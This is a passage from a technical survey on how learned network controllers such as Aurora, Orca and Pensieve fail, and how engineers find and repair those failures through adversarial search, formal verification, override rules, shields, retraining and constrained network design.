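An engineer can trace LP's failure to a particular threshold and the rule that follows it. Orca's failures are harder to explain because no single line of code causes them. Yang and colleagues could only suggest that training had not covered the relevant inputs.

### Searching for bad conditions in the whole system

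*AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 congestion controllers in the Linux kernel, including versions that use several paths at once. It extends a 2019 workshop paper by Gilad and colleagues on generating adversarial network conditions. Its search generates complete traces of bandwidth and latency and a buffer size, runs the actual kernel code on them over an emulated link, and keeps changing the traces that hurt performance most.

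A controller can't be expected to use new capacity the instant it appears, so comparing it with a perfect one would exaggerate its faults. Ahmed and colleagues often compare it instead with another real controller, whose performance is known to be achievable. They compared each of 17 kernel controllers with the other 16 in two sets of tests, which makes 544 combinations. In 448 of them, the search found conditions in which the tested controller did worse than the other. A high count is unsurprising, because controllers make different trade-offs and almost any of them will do worse than another in some conditions. The size of the performance gap varied greatly.

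The search exposed a rare bug in the Linux kernel that makes TCP stop sending packets until a timer runs out. It also exposed a fault, confirmed by a maintainer of BBR, in which a connection suddenly lowers its rate and does not recover. This fault is much like Orca's prolonged drop, but its cause is in handwritten code that people have reviewed and used for years.

Updates can also introduce weaknesses. Ahmed and colleagues found conditions in which the original version of BBR achieved more than five times the throughput of version 3. A designer who tested version 3 only on typical links could miss these conditions, just as the designers of a learned controller can miss a region between their training traces where it behaves badly.

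The same kind of search works without access to a system's code or weights. *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (2026) presents LENS, a tool that looks for inputs on which a system performs far worse than the best possible solution. It can test handwritten rules, trained neural networks and language models in the same way. On traffic routing and cluster scheduling, it found large gaps from the optimum in learned systems that had scored well on average. Falling short of the optimum is a broader kind of failure than violating a requirement, because a system can do so without taking any single action that an engineer would call wrong.

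### What a network check and a running test each miss

A formal check of Orca's neural network could not find the two kernel faults, because neither is in the neural network. It also can't measure how much harm a bad action does, because that depends on how Cubic and the link respond over the following seconds. DeepRM's violations on a full cluster did no harm, and it took the tests of Orca to show that a series of small windows could waste much of a link's capacity.

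Testing can't show that a controller has no failures, even when an adversary chooses the conditions. In *CCLab*, four of the six controllers did worse on a trace built against another controller than on the one built against them. For Cubic the difference was 11 percentage points, so the adversary trained against Cubic had missed a much worse trace that its rules allowed. The true worst case for each controller may be lower than any figure in the table, and a better search could change how the controllers rank.

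A formal check can determine whether a controller can fail in a precisely described scenario. For example, the whiRL 2.0 proof for the overloaded link covers every history within its limits, which no number of emulated runs could do. Random tests would also be unlikely to find Aurora's failure on an idle link if that failure depends on a narrow pattern of measurements.

A replay would help show how serious that failure is. An engineer could run the retrained Aurora alone on an emulated link that carries 1,000 packets per second, start it at 400, and give it the history from the counterexample. If the rate then fell to the minimum under ordinary variations in delay, the fault would be real and easy to trigger. If Aurora soon raised its rate, the failure would probably need a pattern that real links seldom produce. The emulators that Yang, Chen and Ahmed and their colleagues used could run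 this test in minutes, but only recordings of live traffic could show how often the triggering conditions occur for users.

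## What can be done once a failure is found?

The quickest way to repair a failed requirement is to leave the neural network as it is and add a few lines of code that replace the bad action. Retraining the network, redesigning it or choosing a different one takes longer. These slower repairs can remove the cause of the failure, which the added code leaves in place, but an engineer then has to repeat every earlier check on the new network.

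Eliyahu and colleagues list three uses for a counterexample. It can indicate that the network had too little training, serve as extra training data, and identify a situation where a handwritten rule should override the network.

### Override rules

*Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (Katz, 2020) defines an override rule as a triple ⟨P, Q, α⟩, where P is a condition on the network's input, Q is a condition on its output and α is an action. Whenever P and Q both hold, the system takes action α, whatever the network chose. DeepRM has had such a rule from the start. Its network sometimes selects an empty place in the job queue, and when it does, the designers' code makes the scheduler wait.

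P and Q have the same form as in a verification query, so a failed query already contains most of a rule. For Aurora's failure to slow down on an overloaded link, the rule could be:

- **P:** in all ten intervals, latency is close to its minimum and the sending ratio is at least 2
- **Q:** the output is 0 or more
- **α:** use an output of −1 instead

With this rule, every decision in this scenario lowers the sending rate, so the requirement holds without further proof. The rule adds a few comparisons per decision and does not change Aurora's behavior outside the scenario.

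The same rule could do harm on a faulty link that drops half of all packets at random, where the sending ratio stays at about 2 however slowly Aurora sends. If the neural network's output is 0 or more, the rule overrides it at every step, and the rate halves every 28 intervals until it reaches the minimum. Without the rule, Aurora might have kept a useful rate.

A better rule would also check whether slowing down helps. If the sender started at twice the link's capacity, 28 cuts bring its rate down to capacity and end the loss. If it started at eight times capacity, they reduce the loss from about 88% to 75%. If the loss hasn't changed after 28 cuts, congestion is probably not the cause, and the rule should stop cutting the rate.

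Katz also wrote a rule to keep Custard, the first version of Aurora, from getting stuck at a low rate. If the input and the chosen action have been identical for ten rounds, the rule blocks that action in the next round, so Custard has to choose another. On a link that is already full, a forced change could only make things worse, and Katz notes that in practice the rule should perhaps apply only when conditions are steady and good.

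This rule would probably not fix the idle-link failure that Eliyahu and colleagues later found in Aurora. Real measurements vary slightly, so ten identical inputs in a row would be rare. The failure may also alternate between two histories, so the input would change at every step and the rule would never apply. Even if the rule did apply, it would block only one exact output. Aurora's output is a continuous number, so the network could replace −0.2 with −0.2001 and keep slowing down.

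Rules can also conflict. Katz describes a controller with two actions, A and B. One rule blocks A for certain inputs, including (2, 1). Another engineer, worried that the controller might choose B forever, adds a rule that blocks B for one step after three B's in a row. If the input stays at (2, 1), the controller chooses B three times and then has no permitted action left, so the system stops.

To avoid deadlocks, Katz writes the rules in scenario-based modelling, a method that builds a program from small, separate descriptions of wanted and unwanted behavior. A model checker can then search for deadlocks each time someone adds a rule. His rule for DeepRM blocks every empty place in the queue but never the option to wait, so it can't cause a deadlock.

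### Handing control to a fallback

A run-time shield checks the network's proposed actions and switches to another controller when an action would break a requirement. This is useful when an engineer can recognise a bad action but can't name a single correct replacement. The shield guarantees the requirement only if the fallback controller meets it in every state where it takes over.

For Pensieve, a natural fallback is the buffer-based rule that outperformed the network in most of Rotman and colleagues' tests where network conditions differed from those in training. Orca can already fall back on Cubic, because an output of 0 leaves Cubic's window unchanged. However, a handwritten rule may not meet the requirement being checked, even if it has been used for a long time.

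Suppose Orca must not shrink its window after a period of short queues. Its last window was 150 packets, Cubic's new value is 100, and the neural network outputs 120. The shield rejects 120 because it is below 150. If the shield then falls back on Cubic, the window drops to 100, which violates the requirement by more than 120 would have.

Keeping the window at 150 would satisfy the requirement by construction, but the shield's condition for intervening has to include packet loss as well as delay. On a link with almost no buffer, delay stays short even while the sender loses half of its packets, so a shield that checked only delay would prevent Orca from slowing down in the overloaded-link scenario.

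When a shield intervenes, the fallback may also perform worse than the network would have. Interventions stay rare if the shield checks only the action the network is about to take. A stricter shield could require proof that the action would stay acceptable under small measurement errors. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Orca failed such a check in more than 95% of its decisions, so this shield would fall back to Cubic almost all the time.

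### More training

Engineers usually test ordinary software against a fixed list of requirements before releasing it. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest similarly using their repeated checks during training to decide when a network is ready.

Aurora never passed. The two requirements that it met from the first episode were that its rate eventually changes on an idle link and eventually falls on an overloaded one. Pensieve, which they checked after each of ten episodes, also learned early on what it would ever learn from the list. (Eliyahu and colleagues don't define an episode. In a later study with the same training framework, Aurora needed about 3,000 epochs to reach a good policy, so each of the seven episodes was probably a long block of training.)

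Eliyahu and colleagues conjecture that heavy penalties led both controllers to learn a few requirements at once and leave the rest unlearned, extending an idea they had proposed about Pensieve's penalty for freezing. If they are right, a designer has to change the reward or the training data, or add an override rule.

More training can make a controller worse at meeting a requirement. As Yang and colleagues trained Orca in the usual way, its reward rose, but it met their requirement about window changes less and less well. In the diffRL study, however, the larger Pensieve network improved on one property as training went on. The effect of more training probably depends on whether actions that raise the reward also tend to satisfy the requirement.

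### Penalties for forbidden actions

Designers can also put a requirement into the reward. In *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues (2022) ran a small rule-based program alongside Aurora during training. Whenever Aurora took an action the program forbade, it received a penalty instead of its normal reward.

Their rule forbade a third rate increase in a row, to stop Aurora from taking bandwidth from other senders. The size of the penalty mattered. Penalties smaller than 2 didn't change Aurora's behavior enough, and penalties of 10 or more kept it from learning its main task. They settled on 4.5. (Their formula subtracts the penalty, but they give its value as −4.5, which would make it a bonus. This looks like a slip in the sign.)

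| | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with three or more increases in a row | 9% to 11% | About 0.34% |
| Training needed for a good policy | About 3,000 epochs | About 40,000 epochs |
| Final reward | Similar | Similar |

The penalty therefore worked as intended, but it required about 13 times as much training. It gives no guarantee, because a few violations remained and a formal check would still find them. Yerushalmi and colleagues also did not measure how much bandwidth other senders received. Aurora could satisfy the rule with rare large increases and frequent small cuts, which might be no fairer. The original violation rate of 9% to 11% is also weak evidence of greedy behavior, since a sender that randomly raised or lowered its rate with equal probability would complete three increases in a row at 12.5% of steps.

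The new rule also conflicts with the idle-link requirement. On a perfectly steady idle link, Aurora's inputs never change, so a version without random actions must either raise its rate at every step, which breaks the new rule, or never raise it, which leaves the link idle. Random actions during training hide this conflict because they interrupt runs of increases. Aurora could satisfy both requirements only if its inputs included its own recent actions, which they don't.

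### Retraining on counterexamples

A counterexample is most useful as training data when its correct answer is known. In supervised learning, a designer can add the input with the right label and train again. Yang and colleagues describe Ouroboros, a 2023 system that uses a verifier to find counterexamples during training. Its method for choosing where to search works only for supervised learning.

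Reinforcement learning needs more than an input and a label, because the simulator has to calculate what happens after the action. A counterexample for Aurora doesn't contain enough information for that. Its 30 numbers leave out the link's capacity, the size of the queue and the current sending rate. Many different links could produce the same history, and some counterexamples contain a history that no link could produce.

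For the idle-link failure, a designer could start Aurora at 40% of a link's capacity and add small variations in delay until the measurements resemble the counterexample. Training on such links would reward the network for speeding up in that situation. A quicker method would be to adjust the weights directly to raise the output at the counterexample, since the correct direction is known from the requirement. But the same weights determine all of Aurora's other decisions, so the adjustment could make the network violate a requirement it used to meet.

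Either method needs a loop of finding a counterexample, retraining, and running every check again. Correcting the output for one input doesn't correct it for every nearby input, so the solver may return a slightly different counterexample each time. The loop ends with a proof if the solver returns UNSAT, but nothing guarantees that it will. The checks would often take less time than the retraining, since most of Aurora's checks took seconds.

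Eliyahu and colleagues proposed this kind of retraining for whiRL but left it to future work, so there is no evidence yet that it would repair the failures they found.

### Choosing among trained networks

A designer who has trained several networks may not need to repair any of them. Amir and colleagues developed a way to pick the network most likely to cope with unfamiliar conditions, without having to specify the correct action. They assume that good networks make similar decisions while bad ones make different mistakes, which they call the Karenina hypothesis after the opening line of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*.

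The method first measures how far apart the outputs of two networks can be on any input in a chosen range. For networks N₁ and N₂, this is the smallest α for which

|N₁(x) − N₂(x)| ≤ α, for every x in the range

The solver receives both networks side by side, and a binary search like the one in whiRL 2.0 narrows down α. A network's disagreement score is its average α against all the others.

Suppose networks A and B differ by at most 0.2, A and C by at most 1.5, and B and C by at most 1.4. Each network's score is the average of its two figures, which gives 0.85 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.45 for C, so C is the outlier. Amir and colleagues removed the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, rescored the rest, and repeated this until the remaining scores were similar or a set number of rounds had passed.

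Amir and colleagues tried the method on their 16 Aurora networks, only seven of which had coped with heavy loss on a link with a shallow buffer. The method first removed the four networks that did worst on that link. It eventually removed all nine poor ones, and the last network left was the best of the 16. The removed networks also scored badly when the researchers changed how often each starting condition occurred. The method worked again on a new set of Aurora networks trained for much longer.

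An ordinary gradient search could not replace the solver. It often missed the inputs on which two networks differed most, so it underestimated their disagreement, and in most cases it kept networks that generalized poorly.

The method's main drawback is that it requires training and comparing many networks. Amir and colleagues trained more than 100 to obtain the 16, which form 120 pairs. If outputs can differ by at most 2 and the designer wants α to within 0.01, each pair takes eight queries, for a total of 960. The method also discards good networks, including six of the seven good Auroras.

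The method does not protect against a fault that most of the networks share. Nine of the 16 Auroras were poor, and the method still worked because they were poor in different ways. If most of the 16 had learned to cut their rate on an idle link, they would have agreed, and the method would have removed the few that sped up. A designer should therefore also check the chosen network against explicit requirements. With 16 candidates, there is a fair chance that at least one passes.

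### Training with a verifier in the loop

Yang and colleagues built the formal check into training. Their system, C3, starts from Orca's design and training method and adds a second reward, which rises as the network gets closer to provably meeting a requirement. They later renamed the system Canopy, but the figures here come from the 2024 version, C3.

Their main requirement has two parts, both about queuing delay on a scale from 0 to 1:

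- if recent delays were all between 0 and 0.25, the window must not shrink
- if recent delays were all between 0.75 and 1, the window must not grow

At each training step, C3 replaces the measured delays with one of these ranges and leaves the other inputs at their current values. The inputs then form a box, stored as a centre c and a list of half-widths e. A layer with weight matrix M turns the centre into M·c (plus any constant terms) and the half-widths into |M|·e, where |M| contains the absolute values of the weights. After the last layer, the box is an interval that contains every output the network could give for those delays, and perhaps some it could not give.

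As an example of the calculation, a toy controller takes one input, the delay d, and outputs a = 0.1 − 0.8d. Cubic's window and the previous window are both 100 packets.

| Step | Short queues | Long queues |
|---|---|---|
| Range of d | 0 to 0.25 | 0.75 to 1 |
| Centre and half-width of d | 0.125 and 0.125 | 0.875 and 0.125 |
| Centre and half-width of a | 0 and 0.1 | −0.6 and 0.1 |
| Window, 2^(2a) × 100 | 87.1 to 114.9 | 37.9 to 50.0 |
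| Change in window | −12.9 to +14.9 | −62.1 to −50.0 |
| Permitted change | 0 or more | 0 or less |
| Share of the interval permitted | 14.9 / 27.8 ≈ 0.53 | 1 |

The verifier's reward is the average of the two shares, about 0.77. C3 combines it with Orca's ordinary reward R:

total reward = (1 − λ)·R + λ·(verifier's reward)

With λ = 0.25, the value Yang and colleagues chose, and an ordinary reward R of 0.6, the total is about 0.64. If training raises the constant in the controller from 0.1 to 0.15, the share for short queues rises to 0.78 and the total to about 0.67. At 0.2 the controller meets both parts and the total is 0.70, provided R stays the same. A yes-or-no check would have failed the controller at both 0.1 and 0.15, so the improvement between them would not have raised the total.

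The share has weaknesses as a measure of progress. An interval of possible changes from −10 to +90 packets scores 0.9, while one from −1 to +1 scores 0.5, although its worst cut is ten times smaller. An interval entirely on the wrong side scores 0 whether the window would shrink by one packet or by 50, so the score doesn't indicate which way to adjust a controller that is wrong for every delay in the range. C3 reduces this problem by dividing each delay range into five parts, because the network may act correctly in some of them. The division also makes the intervals tighter.

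C3 met the requirements much more often than Orca, but still far from always. For the final tests, Yang and colleagues divided each range into 50 parts and calculated the share of parts with a proof.

| Requirement | Orca | C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Short queues: parts proved | 14% to 43% | 67% to 75% |
| Long queues: parts proved | 24% to 44% | 54% to 69% |
| 5% delay error: decisions with all 50 parts proved | Under 5% | 44% to 70% |

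(The last row is for a separate C3 network, trained for robustness to measurement errors.) Training with a verifier therefore does not prove that the controller always behaves well. Yang and colleagues first made the requirement a strict constraint, but that problem was too hard to solve, so they turned the constraint into a weighted reward. An engineer who needs a guarantee would still have to add a shield for the decisions without a proof.

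C3's 95th-percentile queuing delay was 29% to 78% lower than Orca's with deep buffers, which hold five times as much data as the link carries in one round trip. With buffers a fifth of that size, it was 7% to 38% lower. C3 also lost 18% to 30% fewer packets than Orca with the smaller buffers, because it stopped enlarging its window once queues were long.

On highly variable links with deep buffers, C3 used 7.5% less bandwidth than Orca. Yang and colleagues explain that the controller waits for the queue to drain below the threshold before it reacts, which wastes capacity when bandwidth suddenly rises. With the smaller buffers, C3 used as much bandwidth as Orca or up to 5% more. On the random traces in *CCLab*, Canopy's bandwidth use was also lower than Orca's, by about six percentage points.

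Giving the verifier more weight reduces delay further but also lowers bandwidth use. Raising λ from 0.25 to 0.5 cut delay by another 32% and bandwidth use by 8.2%, and raising it to 0.75 cut them by 42% and 10.1%. Yang and colleagues picked the best-performing of several settings, so the published comparison with Orca may favor C3 somewhat, although they also picked Orca's best saved version.

C3 takes longer to train than Orca because it runs the bound calculation ten times per step, once for each of the five parts of both delay ranges. It trains at 6.2 epochs per second, compared with Orca's 29.6, so 50,000 epochs take about two and a quarter hours instead of 28 minutes. These speeds were measured on a pool of 256 processor cores. The extra computation is needed only during training, and the finished controller runs without the verifier.

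C3 can't yet train for requirements about sequences of decisions, such as "the rate eventually rises", because these need a model of how the network responds. Its rule for short queues forbids the endless rate cuts that Eliyahu and colleagues found in Aurora, but a controller that kept its window constant on a half-empty link would still satisfy that rule.

### Designing controllers that are easier to check

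Some failures are hard to check or repair because of choices designers made before training. Eliyahu and colleagues recommend avoiding inputs that depend closely on each other. Their example is Pensieve, which takes both throughputs and download times as inputs, so the checks had to hold one of the two constant. If the network received only one of them, a single query could cover a range of conditions.

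Removing too many inputs can do harm. Aurora doesn't receive its own sending rate as an input, and adding it would let Aurora detect when it has slowed down too much. But Aurora might then perform worse on links faster than those in its training. The search for cycles would also no longer work while the rate was falling, because no state would repeat.

Using a smaller network is an easier improvement when it performs equally well, as the smaller Pensieve network very nearly did in the diffRL tests. Eliyahu and colleagues also advise using activation functions that most solvers support, such as ReLU, though this matters less with newer solvers.

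A designer can also build some requirements into the network so that training cannot break them. For example, a ReLU network's output will never fall when a certain input rises if the weights from that input to the first layer, and all weights in later layers, are kept at 0 or more. Raising the input then never lowers the value of any neuron, so it cannot lower the output. To ensure instead that the output never rises with the input, the designer can keep the weights from that input at 0 or less and the later weights at 0 or more.

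Pensieve would need one more change, because it scores each bitrate separately, which lets its choice jump between distant bitrates. The network could instead output a single number that never falls as measured throughput rises, with five fixed thresholds dividing the number's range among the six bitrates. An increase in measured throughput, however large, could then never lead to a lower bitrate. This guarantee is stronger than the diffRL property, which covered only small changes and allowed drops of up to two levels.

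The same constraint would make Aurora's fixed scenarios very easy to check. Suppose its output can never rise when a latency gradient, latency ratio or sending ratio rises. The output on an idle link, as Eliyahu and colleagues define it, is then lowest when every latency gradient is 0.01, every latency ratio is 1.01 and every sending ratio is 1. An engineer could run the network once on those 30 numbers. If the output is positive, Aurora speeds up for every history in the scenario. One more run, with latency gradients of −0.01, latency ratios of 1 and sending ratios of 2, would show whether Aurora always slows down on an overloaded link.

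These constraints limit what the network can learn, and the resulting loss of reward is unknown for Aurora and Pensieve, whose designers did not use them. A constraint that is almost always right could also be wrong in some cases. For example, a sudden jump in measured throughput might be an error that a cautious video player would do better to ignore.
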